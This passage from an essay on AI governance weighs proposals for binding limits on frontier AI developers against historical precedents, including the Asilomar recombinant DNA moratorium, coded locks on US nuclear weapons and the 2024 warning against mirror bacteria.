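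A law would address the competitive problem better than promises would. It could punish companies that broke the rules and make clear that rivals may slow down together, which courts might otherwise treat as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such cooperation would be lawful. Amodei wants compulsory audits and a regulator that can block dangerous models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but they haven't explained what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that exceeded them.

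Critics, including the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, suspect that the leading companies want rules that only they can afford. Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials in charge of the off switch. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the companies are capturing their regulators, which he says usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. Both of Le Pogam's concerns are reasons to write the thresholds carefully. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves a regulator to decide where that is.

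### Costly controls that people accepted

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab.

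In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared. The scientists had stopped while stopping was still easy and then made a decision they could revise, much as Collingridge would later recommend. The moratorium did delay their work, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a mistake.

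The US government accepted a different kind of drawback when it put coded locks on nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe where allied aircraft carried American bombs, and found little to stop someone from taking or using a bomb without permission. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, although some officers feared that the locks would fail or cause delays in a war. This was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the locks protected the United States against thieves, rogue officers and unreliable allies whether or not the Soviet Union had similar ones.

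Even an order from the president did not guarantee meaningful control. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. If so, every crew could have unlocked its missiles. The Air Force has denied Blair's claim.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural organisms. Immune systems and predators might not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells but gave up that goal. The group thought building one would take at least another decade, so nobody had a product to lose. Their proposal also left researchers free to make individual mirror molecules for medicines. No one has yet been able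 to build a mirror bacterium, so we don't know whether researchers would still hold back if they could.

### What AI lacks

AI has some of the same advantages. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and the leaders of two of them are asking for limits. Aguirre's tool AI would also leave developers plenty of useful work, as the mirror life proposal does for biologists.

Far more money is at stake in AI than was at stake in recombinant DNA in 1974. Hardly anyone earned a living from recombinant DNA then, and Genentech, the first major company in the field, was not founded until 1976. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its new shareholders expect a return.

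AI developers also have no common authority. The NIH could withhold the public grants that most American biologists depended on, and Kennedy could give orders to the armed forces. No institution has similar power over developers in both the United States and China. In a statement reproduced by Clark, supporters including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence acknowledge that countries as well as companies face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

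Defining what developers should not build is also harder in AI than in biology, where researchers can say what a mirror bacterium is. OpenAI proposes to measure a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate that accuracy differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

Safeguards are most likely to survive without a law if, like the coded locks, they benefit their owner whatever rivals do. Anthropic is using part of its delay to make its models harder to steal, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses. Any company with valuable models has a reason to do this. But a company falls behind if it alone has people study each new model before that model helps to build the next one, so this safeguard will probably need a rule that binds competitors too.
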